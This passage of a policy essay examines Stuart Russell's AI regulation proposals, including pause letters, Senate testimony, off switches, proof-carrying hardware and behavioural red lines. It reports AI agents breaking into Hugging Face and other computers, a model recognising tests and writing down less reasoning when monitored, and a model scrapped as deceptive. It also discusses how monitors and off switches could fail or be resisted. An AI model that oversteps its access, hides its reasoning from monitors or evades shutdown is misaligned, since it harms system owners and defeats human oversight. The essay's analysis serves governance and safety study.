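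The last objection was that nothing useful would happen in six months. One of Aaronson's readers predicted that Congress would turn the issue into a partisan circus. Another wanted 18 months, which he thought was long enough for a government to write rules and short enough to make it hurry. The institute conceded that its proposals would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" but said that a pause would help build the political will for them. This is a reasonable defence of the letter as a way to draw attention, but a weaker defence of the pause itself, which could have expired before the rules were written.

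### From a pause to a prohibition

No general pause followed. When a World Economic Forum interviewer raised this with Russell in 2023, he called it "up for debate" and mentioned that OpenAI had said it would not be training GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second statement, about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in nearly every kind of thinking. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing it until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably. Russell signed, and the institute soon counted almost 65,000 signatures.

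In a comment published by the Future of Life Institute, Russell called the request a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers say could well cause human extinction. He described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described the same statement as an unequivocal call for a global ban.

Russell's reading fits the condition about safety, because governments also prohibit the sale of a drug until its maker shows that it meets their standards. It fits the condition about public support less well, because a developer who proved that a superintelligent system was safe would still have to wait if most people did not want it.

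The second statement avoids one of Aaronson's objections, since the signatories gave a condition for ending the prohibition instead of a number of months. They did not explain how to enforce it. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, reported that Dean Ball and other critics complained that the statement lacked detail on how to carry out a moratorium. Defenders, including the writer Scott Alexander, replied that a statement of consensus is valuable in itself.

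### The companies' own reasons for slowing down

In 2023 the institute guessed that the companies would privately like a pause but felt too much competitive pressure to start one. Their employees said something similar in public on 28 July 2026, when 1,134 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list, shows that 267 of them signed anonymously. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

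The signatories asked the American government to support international work on ways to control how fast the most advanced AI develops. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the writer Zvi supports the request and stresses that it does not call for any change of pace now. The signatories therefore asked for less than those who signed the 2023 letter. But they did ask for mechanisms that were missing in 2023, including a way for companies to slow down together, and whose absence made the first letter hard to carry out.

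Their main reason was also new. According to The Decoder, they believe AI companies are close to automating AI research, so that systems could improve faster than people learn to understand or control them. Russell's reasons in 2023 concerned people already using the systems, as well as what later models might do. Both groups feared that people's understanding of AI would fall behind its capabilities, but neither based its case on models copying human goals.

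By then the government had already held back some models, but only after they were trained. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures restricted who could use a finished model, so they would not have prevented an accident inside a company.

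The attack on Hugging Face was an accident of this kind. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its frontier-model development. In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported that month that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

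These pauses were shorter and narrower than the one the signatories had requested in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents misbehaved again. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had put additional safeguards in place.

Pachocki's explanation was close to what Russell had said in 2023. He wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". Russell had inferred the lack of control from how developers build and train language models, while OpenAI stopped only after its agents had broken into another company. Aaronson had written in 2023 that one major human tragedy might be enough to win him over to a pause, and the break-in was less serious than that.

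The companies also kept the decision to restart for themselves. Under the 2023 letter, outside experts would have audited the safety protocols, and governments could have imposed a moratorium on a company that refused to pause. OpenAI can resume once it is confident in its own safeguards, and a company that loses money every week it waits has a strong incentive to decide that its safeguards are good enough.

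## What Russell and colleagues told legislators

Russell testified to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023 and did not ask for a pause. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, doubted a pause would ever happen and compared AI to a gold rush with few law enforcers, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He wanted proposals he could turn into law, and he thought the voluntary safety commitments that seven AI companies had made at the White House that month were too vague to enforce.

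*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* proposes urgent rules for current problems, basic safety requirements, a new agency, international coordination and more research, and ends with an idea about computer hardware. The other two witnesses were Bengio and Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

Russell admitted that nobody yet knew how to write a rule that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human survival. He therefore proposed rules against particular kinds of misconduct, and warned that a system could obey all of them and still do harm.

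### Licences and registration

A regulator first has to know who is building what. Russell wanted governments to license providers and register hardware, software and possibly large training runs. He thought this need not be a heavy burden. An American restaurant needs about ten permits, yet about 50,000 new restaurants open each year.

The comparison is more reassuring about paperwork than about inspections. A health inspector knows what a dirty kitchen looks like, but Russell believes nobody can tell whether a model is safe by examining its parameters. His argument about opacity better supports registering training runs, because a developer knows in advance roughly how much computing power a run will use, even if nobody can predict what the finished model will do.

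Several of the urgent measures Russell proposed would make sense even if he were wrong about language models. They include labels on machine-made content, a right to know whether one is talking to a person or a machine, and a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people. He also wanted researchers to have access to companies' data. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that his group had spent three years negotiating such access with a large social media platform, which then backed out.

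### Removal from the market

Russell's main safety requirement was that regulators immediately withdraw any system that behaves unacceptably, and possibly fine its provider. His examples included a system copying itself, breaking into other computers, defaming real people and helping to make biological weapons. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a withdrawn system should stay off the market until its provider could demonstrate that the system would never repeat the behavior.

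Russell expected the risk of losing a product overnight to change how companies spend their money. A company facing that risk would have a strong reason to find out how its product works, or to build one that it does understand. He estimated that investors were putting about $10 billion a month into AGI start-ups, far more than any government agency could spend on safety.

This proposal relies heavily on the claims that language models are opaque and that safety fine-tuning leaves gaps. But if those claims are right, the rule, applied literally, would ban large language models after a short delay, because no developer could get one back on the market after a violation. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 million answers a day and defames someone once in ten billion answers. It would break the rule about once every 100 days, and the developer could not show that it wouldn't happen again. When developers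 say that preventing such behaviour is too hard, Russell's answer is that "this is no excuse."

A regulator might tolerate rare defamation but not a single break-in. That would be more practical, but it would mean choosing an acceptable failure rate for each kind of harm, which Russell did not do.

Removing models from the market also does not address those that were never on it, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A rule to prevent accidents like that one would have to cover tests inside companies.

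Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, said consumers often ignore recalls. This matters less for a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can turn it off. A bigger problem is that a regulator may never hear of a chatbot's misconduct. All three witnesses agreed that companies should have to report serious failures, and Russell pointed out that a recall can't happen without a report.

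### A duty to be able to switch a system off

Russell took his next requirement from guidelines that the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, had published in 2018. A provider must have a demonstrably effective way to terminate a system and any copies or other active programs it has made. The provider must use this method under certain conditions, such as when the system starts copying itself.

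If nobody can rule out a dangerous failure in advance, it makes sense to require a way of stopping one. Amodei supported the idea for this reason. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that, at least once, developers would probably test a model, conclude that it was safe, and be wrong.

But an off switch on the developer's servers can't stop a copy that has escaped to someone else's, which is when people would need it most. Someone also has to notice that something is wrong, and OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents only after the victim had announced it.

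A model's goals matter more for the off switch than for Russell's other proposals, because they may give the model a reason to resist being switched off. In an assistance game, a machine would accept being switched off because it is uncertain about human preferences. Nobody has shown that training gives language models this uncertainty, so a provider would have to test the switch on a system that might be trying to defeat it. The problem is the same whether the model's goals came from imitating people or from a badly chosen reward.

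### An agency, a treaty and research

Russell gave several reasons for a new federal agency. The government needed more expertise in AI, and Congress could not pass laws quickly enough to keep up. The European Union had left language models out of the first draft of its AI Act and had to add a new section for them. America would also find it hard to negotiate with other countries if many agencies shared responsibility for AI.

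Blumenthal worried that the industry might capture the agency, and suggested letting citizens sue companies as a safeguard. The three witnesses nodded. Amodei raised a concern closer to Russell's critique. He said that if nobody can measure whether a system is dangerous, the whole regulatory apparatus will be a rubber stamp.

Russell argued that every state wants AI to remain safe and under human control, so international agreement should be possible, as it was on nuclear safety and ozone-damaging chemicals. Governments do share this interest, but each also wants to get ahead. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) gave more weight to getting ahead. His first recommendation was to secure the supply of chips and protect finished models from theft, so that America would keep its lead and could therefore impose strict standards on its own companies.

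Russell told the senators that people had slightly overstated the threat from China. He had visited a month earlier and said that developers there were mostly building inferior copies of American systems.

Russell mentioned proposals for an international research body like CERN, the European physics laboratory, though he thought it could coordinate and fund work in many places without a central site. He also wanted far more American public money for AI safety, funding for which then came mostly from foundations and private individuals. His critique does not show that the research will succeed, but it supports this funding proposal most directly, since a government that wants provably safe AI has to pay someone to invent it.

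### Computers that run only what is proved safe

None of these rules would stop a criminal who ignores them. Russell thought it essentially impossible to police the spread of software, so he returned to his earlier idea of building safety checks into hardware. Factories for advanced chips cost tens of billions of dollars, and he proposed using this bottleneck to change which programs computers will run. Most computers today, which he called type A, run any program they don't recognise as malicious. A type B computer would run a program only after verifying that it was safe.

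The most ambitious version uses proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula described in 1997. It works roughly like this:

1. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, a set of exact rules such as "a program may read only the memory set aside for it".
2. A programmer writes a program and derives a mathematical statement which, if true, guarantees that the program obeys the policy.
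3. The programmer finds a proof of that statement and attaches it to the program.
4. The computer derives the statement again from the program itself and checks every step of the proof.
5. If every step is valid, the computer runs the program. Otherwise it refuses.

Suppose a program adds up the numbers in memory slots 1 to 100, and the policy doesn't allow it to read any others. The proof would show that the program stays within the permitted range because its counter starts at 1, goes up by 1 each time, and stops after 100. If someone changes the program to read slot 101, the proof no longer matches it and the computer won't run it. Finding a proof for a large program can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical and doesn't require trusting the programmer.

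It is hard to decide what to prove about a language model. Running one mostly means multiplying and adding numbers in a fixed order. A programmer could prove that the program stays within its own memory, but the same proof would work for a harmless model and a dangerous one, because they may differ only in the values of their parameters. To prove that a model never defames anyone, someone would have to define defamation mathematically, then show that no conversation could lead the model's billions of parameters to produce it. According to Russell's critique, nobody understands the parameters well enough to do this. A type B computer would therefore refuse every current language model if its policy required proofs about what the model says, and would accept them all if it required only the proof about memory.

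Proofs are more promising for the ordinary software around a model, such as the program that restricts a shop's chatbot to a few commands.

Russell suggested starting with a simpler check that an authorised producer has cryptographically signed the software. The signature stops matching if anyone alters the file, so a criminal could not easily modify an approved model and run it on a type B computer. The computer would have to check the parameters as well as the program that loads them. But a signature shows only who approved a model, and whoever decides which producers to authorise would have a great deal of power. Russell preferred proofs partly because they would not need what he called "cumbersome and potentially restrictive licensing authorities".

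Russell told the Senate Judiciary Committee that someone who wanted to avoid these controls would have to spend tens or hundreds of billions of dollars to make their own hardware. That expense would stop a criminal gang, though perhaps not a large state. People could also keep using their old computers for years. Russell admitted that the switch to type B machines would be a "huge lift", but he thought software companies could speed it up by releasing new versions of their products only for those machines.

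### Where Bengio and Amodei differed

The witnesses agreed so often that Blumenthal remarked on the nodding heads, but they wanted different things.

| | Russell | Bengio | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Supported it, but preferred mathematical guarantees | Independent audits, stricter than those for medicines or nuclear power | Models must pass safety tests during training and before release |
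| Licensing | License providers | License companies and people with access to highly capable systems | No proposal |
| Open models | Consider making those who release them liable for misuse | Stop releasing the largest ones | Allow small and medium ones, and be wary of larger ones |
| Regulator | New agency | New agency, plus a UN body | New or existing, provided it acts quickly |

Amodei had the most detailed plan for testing, but he wrote that the science of testing was in its infancy and that it was hard to discover everything a model might do without releasing it widely. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to test whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon, and found that they could fill in some of the difficult steps, though unreliably. Such a test can show that a danger exists much more reliably than it can show that none does. Amodei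 accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially and that this might be necessary.

Russell wanted AI to be as predictable as an aircraft's autopilot. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the nuclear standard had risen from one major core accident in 10,000 years to one in 10 million years, because engineers had learned how reactors work. The American benchmark was still one in 10,000 years in 1997, so he may have been thinking of what designers claim for newer reactors.

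*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) went further than either of them. It proposed strict requirements or outright bans on developing highly advanced AI with methods that might give it goals of its own, until there was clear evidence of safety, and it named reinforcement learning as such a method. Russell considered training by imitation the source of the problem but did not ask the senators to ban it. Developers now use both methods on the same models, so Bengio's rule could cover nearly every advanced system. Bengio estimated at the hearing that the right regulation might make a rogue AI about 100 times less likely, but he did not explain how he calculated this.

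They disagreed most clearly about open models, which anyone can download and change. Bengio had supported open-source software throughout his career, but he pointed out that someone can cheaply retrain a $100 million model to act as, for example, an internet troll. He wanted governments to stop companies from releasing more of the largest models. Amodei thought the open models already released posed fairly limited risks, but he was concerned about later ones because a developer can't monitor a downloaded model or cut off a user who misuses it. Anthropic sells access to models it keeps on its own servers, so restrictions on open models would also help its business.

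Russell compared releasing a dangerous model to selling enriched uranium in supermarkets. If a customer made a bomb, a warning on the packet would not excuse the seller. Liability could make a large company more careful but would do little to deter an anonymous developer with no money.

### The December statement

Russell submitted a shorter statement to a Senate forum on 6 December 2023. He referred the senators to his July testimony for most of his proposals and focused on one principle, that developers should "demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe" before releasing them.

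He had stated this principle in July too, when he joked that more regulations apply to sandwiches than to AI. But his July requirements mainly removed systems after they had misbehaved. In December, Russell asked that no system be released until somebody had proved that it would not copy itself, break into computers, reveal classified information or defame people. The July rules would have let a developer release a language model without such a proof.

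His wording also became firmer. In July he wrote that continuing towards AGI without better safety and understanding was "likely to lead to unacceptable risk", and in December that it "presents an unacceptable risk".

He also extended the termination duty to open models. Every copy would have to register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. But he said in the same statement that people can easily remove the safety training from an open model, and someone who can do that could probably delete the shutdown code too. The rule would work much better on computers that won't run altered software, so it depends heavily on his hardware proposal.

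In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, prepared for the same forum, Bengio (2023) recalled that the most advanced model of 2019 could not reliably count to ten. Russell claimed in July that language models cannot deliberate at length before answering and cannot add long numbers correctly. Later models have made both claims out of date, but none of his proposals depended on them.

### California's SB 1047

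In August 2024 Russell, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders in support of SB 1047, a state bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computation. The bill would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and report serious incidents.

The bill required much less than Russell had asked the Senate to require. Developers had to take reasonable care not to help cause a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon, but they did not have to prove that their models were safe. They also had to be able to shut down the copies of their models under their own control. This limit made the duty achievable but excluded escaped copies, which Russell had wanted to cover. The four men called the bill a bare minimum, so Russell could support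 it and still want proof of safety.

Anthropic at first asked legislators to limit the state's power to act before harm occurred, although Amodei had told the Senate that models should have to pass tests before release. After legislators amended the bill, he wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

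## Behavioural red lines and what developers would have to prove

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care, whereas Russell wants proof, which requires a clearly stated claim. In his 2024 talk, he said it is hard to ask for proof that a system is safe, because "safe" is too general to define and depends on context and culture. But some acts are unsafe by any sensible definition, and people can describe those fairly clearly. A behavioural red line forbids an AI system from performing one of these acts, whatever its user asks.

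Russell and eight other members of a council on the future of AI developed the idea in March 2025 in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*. They discussed nine possible red lines without recommending that governments adopt any of them. One was that AI systems must not break into computers. This red line is a good test of the proposal because AI agents broke into several organisations' computers in 2026.

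### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

A rule about uses limits what people may do with AI, while a rule about behaviours limits what the system itself may do. The European Union's AI Act, for example, restricts using AI for video surveillance. Russell and his co-authors give an example of a rule about behaviours, which is that an agent must not spy on people through webcams, even if this would help it with a legitimate request.

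The difference between a rule against using AI to hack and a behavioural red line against hacking matters most when nobody intends harm. Suppose a traveller asks an agent whether a flight will be cheaper next week, and the agent breaks into the airline's server to read the planned fares. The traveller did not ask for a break-in and may never learn of it. The red line would make the developer responsible, but the rule on use would not apply to anyone.

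Governments usually punish misuse after it happens. With machines, they can also set design requirements beforehand. Russell and his co-authors would combine the two approaches, depending on how severe the harm is and whether developers can feasibly prevent it.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that CHAI helps to lead, wants boundaries around capabilities as well as applications and behaviours, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the countries it covers mostly prohibit uses, whereas the international debate concentrates on capabilities. Under a capability rule, a developer would have to show before release that a model lacks a specified dangerous ability.

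Capabilities are easier to test than behaviour, at least when the aim is to show that a model has one, because a single successful break-in on a practice network proves that the model can hack. But a model can also use this skill to find flaws so that owners can repair them. The law lets locksmiths learn to pick locks for a similar reason, even though it forbids burglary.

The American government made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 in response to a capability. Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* reports that the Commerce Department gave the order three days after the model's release because tests had shown alarming hacking abilities.

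### What makes a good red line

Russell and his co-authors want a red line to have three properties. It should be clear enough that people can measure whether a system has crossed it. Crossing it should be obviously unacceptable, meaning that it does severe harm and offends widely shared norms. It should also be universal, applying in every country and context. In 2024 Russell had also asked for definitions clear enough for a machine to detect violations, and for lines that were politically defensible, because he expected AI companies to lobby heavily against them.

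The co-authors add that compliance should be difficult, and that a simple filter on the system's output should not be enough. They hope red lines will push developers towards better safety engineering. This is an odd criterion for a regulator, who would normally want compliance to be easy. If a simple filter prevented every break-in, there would be no good reason to reject it. The criterion makes more sense as a prediction that simple filters won't work, and for break-ins the prediction is probably right. The same command can be routine maintenance on one computer and a crime on another, so a filter that checks only the command can't distinguish the two.

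Their nine candidates would forbid an AI system from:

- copying itself autonomously
- breaking into computer systems
- advising on weapons of mass destruction
- physically attacking people, except perhaps in lawful military use
- impersonating a human
- defaming real people
- conducting unauthorised surveillance
- disclosing private information without permission
- discriminating

They admit that three of these do not fully meet their own criteria. Whether advice on weapons counts as effective depends on what the user already knows and intends. Defamation has grey areas, and its definition varies between countries. Countries also differ in which groups their discrimination laws protect.

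Russell had used two of the three as examples, defamation in December 2023 and advice on biological weapons in 2024. The problem with the second is more serious because a biological weapon could kill far more people than most other acts on the list. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI site, limits this red line to detailed, actionable help for unauthorised users. That is clearer, but someone still has to decide when a textbook answer becomes actionable.

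Breaking into computers meets the criteria better. Hacking is a crime in most countries, but intelligence agencies also do it. The co-authors suggest a possible military exception for physical attacks but none for hacking. Governments would surely ask for a hacking exception too.

### Defining a break-in

*AI governance through global red lines* recommends drawing one boundary around behaviour that is definitely acceptable and another around behaviour that definitely is not. Experts then work through the cases in between until little ambiguity remains.

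An agent may certainly open a public web page, or log in to its user's account with a password the user supplied. It certainly may not use a stolen password to run commands on a company's server. Three cases in the grey area are:

1. The agent uses a password that an employee left in a public file by mistake.
2. The agent guesses the address of a page that its owner put online but never linked to.
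3. The agent tests the defences of a server that its user falsely claims to own.

A workable definition might be that an AI system must not get around a control that limits access to a computer unless the computer's owner has agreed. Under this definition, the first agent breaks in, but the second doesn't because there was no control to get around. The third does if it gets past the server's defences. That seems harsh, but the developer could have made the agent check who owned the server.

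This definition is clear enough for a court to apply but hard to use in a proof, because examining the agent can't show whether an owner has agreed. A developer could get around this by making agreement something a computer can check. Owners who wanted an agent to test their defences would issue a signed digital permission, and ordinary software between the agent and the network would block logins and commands on any machine without one. That software would still have to let web requests through if the agent needed the open web, and a carefully written web request can exploit a security flaw.

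The campaign's website, Global Call for AI Red Lines, suggests a narrower rule against the uncontrolled release of agents that can attack and disrupt critical infrastructure. This rule would not cover the break-in at the airline unless airline servers counted as critical. The campaign lists the rule among those about behaviours, but it depends on what an agent can do and on the developer's decision to release the agent. A regulator would no longer need to define permission, but would have to decide what counts as critical infrastructure and as an uncontrolled release.

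### What the developer has to prove

Someone who sues a company for harm normally has to show that the company caused it, so the company wins if the evidence is unclear. A red line puts the burden of proof on the developer instead, so unclear evidence keeps the system off the market.

80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* reports that testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether GPT-6 Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Under Russell's rule, the testers' statement would have been enough reason to refuse permission for the release.

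The World Economic Forum article suggests that developers might have to submit a safety case before release. It calls formal proof the gold standard for software but allows other approaches. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists from China and the West, also says developers could use "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs".

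Whether language models can comply at all depends largely on which of these standards applies, because a company's model could pass a demanding set of tests even if nobody could prove anything about it.

Russell and Bengio also signed an earlier statement, in the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. Its signatories want developers to predict how a system will behave in outside tests and after release. These predictions are useful because a regulator can challenge them without understanding the model. If a developer predicts that its agent will attempt a break-in at most once in 100,000 tasks, and outside testers find 20 attempts, the developer understands its system less well than it claimed, even if every attempt failed.

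A regulator could also ask whether the test tasks resemble real ones, or whether a single fault could disable two safeguards at once. *AI governance through global red lines* gives policymakers, regulators and experts the job of defining the red line. Developers whose systems can't meet it must then redesign them.

### Detectors, off switches and penalties

Russell would back up the proof with a detector that nobody can remove and an off switch to use when the detector finds a violation. Detectors suit some red lines better than others. A model that copies itself to another company's servers has to move a very large file whose contents the developer knows, so software can look for that file. A defamation detector would have to determine whether statements about people are true. A detector for break-ins falls somewhere between, because it needs an accurate record of who has given permission.

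In the interview with ERR, Russell said a universal off switch for agents is technically difficult but essential. It would need a cryptographic shutdown code that a dangerous model could not crack, disable or delete while copying itself. A detector and an off switch can cut an attack short, though they can't recover data that has already been stolen.

Fines and liability give companies a financial reason to prevent violations, but *AI governance through global red lines* argues that these penalties cannot deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of human control. Severe penalties can also discourage honesty, because a company that could lose its main product over a single break-in has a reason not to search thoroughly for others. This is one argument for a detector the company doesn't control.

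### The evidence available today

A developer also needs to know how rare break-ins must be. Russell and his co-authors give no figure. Suppose a regulator tolerates one break-in a year across all copies of an agent, which together carry out 10 million tasks a day. The tolerated rate is then about one break-in per 3.65 billion tasks.

Under the same 3/n rule as for medicines, the developer would need about 11 billion tasks without a break-in to show this by testing alone. That equals three years of all use of the product, and companies now replace their models far more often. The developer would therefore have to combine several kinds of evidence.

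| Evidence | What it could support | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of hacking ability | A weak model cannot break in | The strongest models can |
| Tests of behaviour | The agent rarely tries | The model may recognise the tests |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | A monitor catches most attempts | The model may leave its plans out |
| Network restrictions | The agent can reach only approved machines | The restrictions may have faults, and some agents need the open web |
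| Record of past use | Ordinary users rarely cause break-ins | Attackers may cause them, and a new model has no record |

In theory, the layers can reach the target. If the agent attempts a break-in once in 100,000 tasks, it makes 36,500 attempts a year. A monitor that catches 99% of them leaves 365, and network restrictions have to stop all but one of those. The developer could support these figures with tests in which the agent attempted no break-ins in 300,000 tasks, the monitor caught all of 300 attempts, and the network restrictions blocked all of about 1,100. A large company could run such tests in days.

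However, the results would be hard to trust. According to 80,000 Hours, Astra could tell that it was in a test about half the time. If it always behaved well when it could tell, only 150,000 of the 300,000 tasks would count, and the estimate of attempted break-ins would only double. But the tests that tempt a model to hack something may be the easiest to recognise, because real users seldom set up such situations. The half that Astra recognised could therefore include nearly all the tests that tempt it to hack.

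Astra also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The monitor's 99% figure might therefore come from attempts in which the model had not been told about the monitor, and real attempts might be harder to catch.

The calculation also leaves out attackers, who search for prompts that get past a model's safeguards. *AI governance through global red lines* therefore rejects statistical error bounds as insufficient and calls for systems to behave well on essentially all inputs. Nobody knows how to show this for a language model with open access to the internet. A developer could come much closer to showing it by letting the model contact only a short list of machines.

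### Judging the intrusions of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face clearly crossed the line, but a rule limited to released systems would not have covered most of it. The statement on CHAI's website would also cover OpenAI's unreleased research model, because its signatories want developers to prove compliance while training the most advanced models as well as before release.

They also want governments to immediately shut down any system that crosses a red line, along with all its copies. Some of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. Applied literally, the rule would have cut off every customer because of what the model did in a test with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI could have argued that such attacks were far less likely in ordinary use. A sensible regulator would probably have approved a model together with its safeguards and required separate approval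 for tests without them.

A system's beliefs don't affect whether it has broken in under the definition above, which doesn't mention them. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* contrasts OpenAI's agents, which knew what they were doing, with an Anthropic model that wrongly thought it was in a simulation. Both broke in, though the newspaper finds the first case more alarming, and it is more alarming as evidence about the model's character. But if a mistaken belief were an excuse, a developer would benefit from a model that always thought it was in a simulation, and such a model would be extremely dangerous on a real network.

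The newspaper reports that Britain's AI Security Institute also accidentally launched an attack while testing a model. Russell would fine the provider of a system that crosses a red line, but here the tester may have been more to blame. The rule would have to make whoever runs a test responsible for the machines the agent can reach, even if the tester is the government.

### Whether anyone can define or verify a behaviour

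Some critics think lists of forbidden behaviour can never be complete. *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) argues that rules about particular outputs need a separate entry for every dangerous answer, wording and context, so regulators add new entries only after something has gone wrong. It proposes defining red lines by the patterns of reasoning that produce the outputs.

This is a good objection to a list of forbidden questions about chemicals. It is weaker against the rule on break-ins, which depends on whether the owner agreed, not on the agent's method. Testers still have to think of methods, though, so tests can miss a failure nobody has imagined, even if the definition covers it. A rule about patterns of reasoning also requires someone to identify those patterns inside an opaque system.

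Other red lines are harder to define. *AI governance through global red lines* considers a ban on power-seeking, and suggests defining power-seeking as an action that gives a system a substantially greater ability to achieve goals in future. An agent that installs useful software for its owner might meet this definition. The article's alternative, a list of special cases, again has the problem that *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* describes.

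*The Two Boundaries* (2026) adds a mathematical objection based on Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice proved in 1953. The theorem covers any property that some programs have and others don't, and that depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. No procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has such a property.

For example, no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it obeys the rule against break-ins. Suppose a perfect checker existed. Take any harmless program P and write a new program that runs P and then breaks into a server. The new program breaks in only if P finishes, so the checker would reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this for all programs.

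The theorem does not defeat Russell's proposal, because a regulator does not need a checker that works for every program. It can reject any system whose developer fails to supply a proof, even though this will exclude some safe systems. *The Two Boundaries* says that several imperfect safeguards together can make a system safe enough for many purposes. For systems where a single failure is severe, it distinguishes a small remaining risk from none "by construction", and a system with no risk by construction is close to Russell's ideal. The theorem also has little to do with the language model itself, which performs a fixed amount of computation for each word. The model is difficult to check because it has billions of parameters, too many for anyone to analyse.

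### A ban in disguise

*AI governance through global red lines* considers whether developers of current language models could prove that their systems will respect a red line, and concludes that "probably they cannot". It reasons that nobody understands the models well enough, and that a better analysis would probably show that they do cross red lines, because they imitate people. The second reason depends on the more disputed part of Russell's critique, but the first is enough to make critics call the proposal a ban.

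How much the requirement would ban depends on the red line. A chatbot that can only send text to its user can't break into a computer by itself, although a person could run the code it writes, so a rule against break-ins would mostly affect agents with broad internet access. A developer could largely prevent self-replication by keeping the model's parameters where the agent can't reach them. A strict rule against defamation, however, would ban nearly every chatbot.

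Russell replies that a company can always comply by waiting until it knows how to make its system safe. According to InternetUA, he argued in the Guardian in September 2026 that a new aircraft enters service only after it has passed every test and received a certificate, even if this takes more than a year. Amodei had just proposed that the industry slow down. Russell told NDTV, in *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, that this was like driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wanted a barrier that a company could cross only by showing that its system had the necessary safety properties, and he thought a closer reading of Amodei's essay supported one.

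As with the giant birds, the rule is not unfair just because developers cannot comply with it. But anyone who gives this reply also concedes most of the critics' point, because a rule that forbids a product until someone makes a scientific discovery is a ban for as long as the discovery takes. Russell should probably accept that the rule is a ban and argue that it is justified.

Delay is easier to justify for some red lines than for others. Waiting several years is a small sacrifice if a system might help to kill millions of people, but a large one if it only prevents an occasional false statement about a politician, for which courts can already award damages. Waiting also harms people who would have benefited from the system. The guests on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discussed the cancer cures that could be lost to an 18-month pause, a harm that Russell's aircraft comparison leaves out. Users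 could keep their present language models while they wait, as an airline keeps flying its old planes, but only if the rule exempted existing models.

Companies can hold back a model when they want to. In autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed it to be deceptive, and Russell told The Information, in *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, "I think it's about time." But OpenAI did this voluntarily, for one model, while it was already selling another. Delaying a release also doesn't stop a company from building the system, so it would not have protected Hugging Face.

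### Open models and slow harms

If a developer proved that its agent won't break into computers and later published the model's parameters, anyone could remove the safeguards, and the proof would no longer apply to the changed version. Requiring the proof to cover every possible modification would in effect require that nobody could modify the model to break into computers, which is a rule about capability.

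Russell told ERR that open models could become a weapon in the hands of billions of people within a year. He still sees only one solution, a lock built into chips. Governments could stop companies from publishing their most capable models, but this would anger people who value open software. As Zvi argues in *AI #179 Part 2*, no law can both let anyone publish any model they like and deal with catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks. Even a law against publishing would come too late for models that people have already downloaded.

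Red lines also work best for events that happen at a particular time. In his December 2023 statement, Russell imagined chatbots gradually making hundreds of millions of people more hostile to China, until nuclear war became more likely. No single conversation would cross any of the red lines in that statement. He acknowledged there that his red lines were necessary for safety but not sufficient.

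Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) calls for red lines to protect human dignity and agency from erosion, much of which would be gradual. The campaign also acknowledges on its website that harm to children can build up unnoticed at first, and recommends assessments before release and continuous monitoring afterwards. Those measures are more promising than a list of forbidden acts because they can track the same children over months. They would also need a different kind of evidence, such as a comparison with children who don't use the system.

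### Risk thresholds and liability

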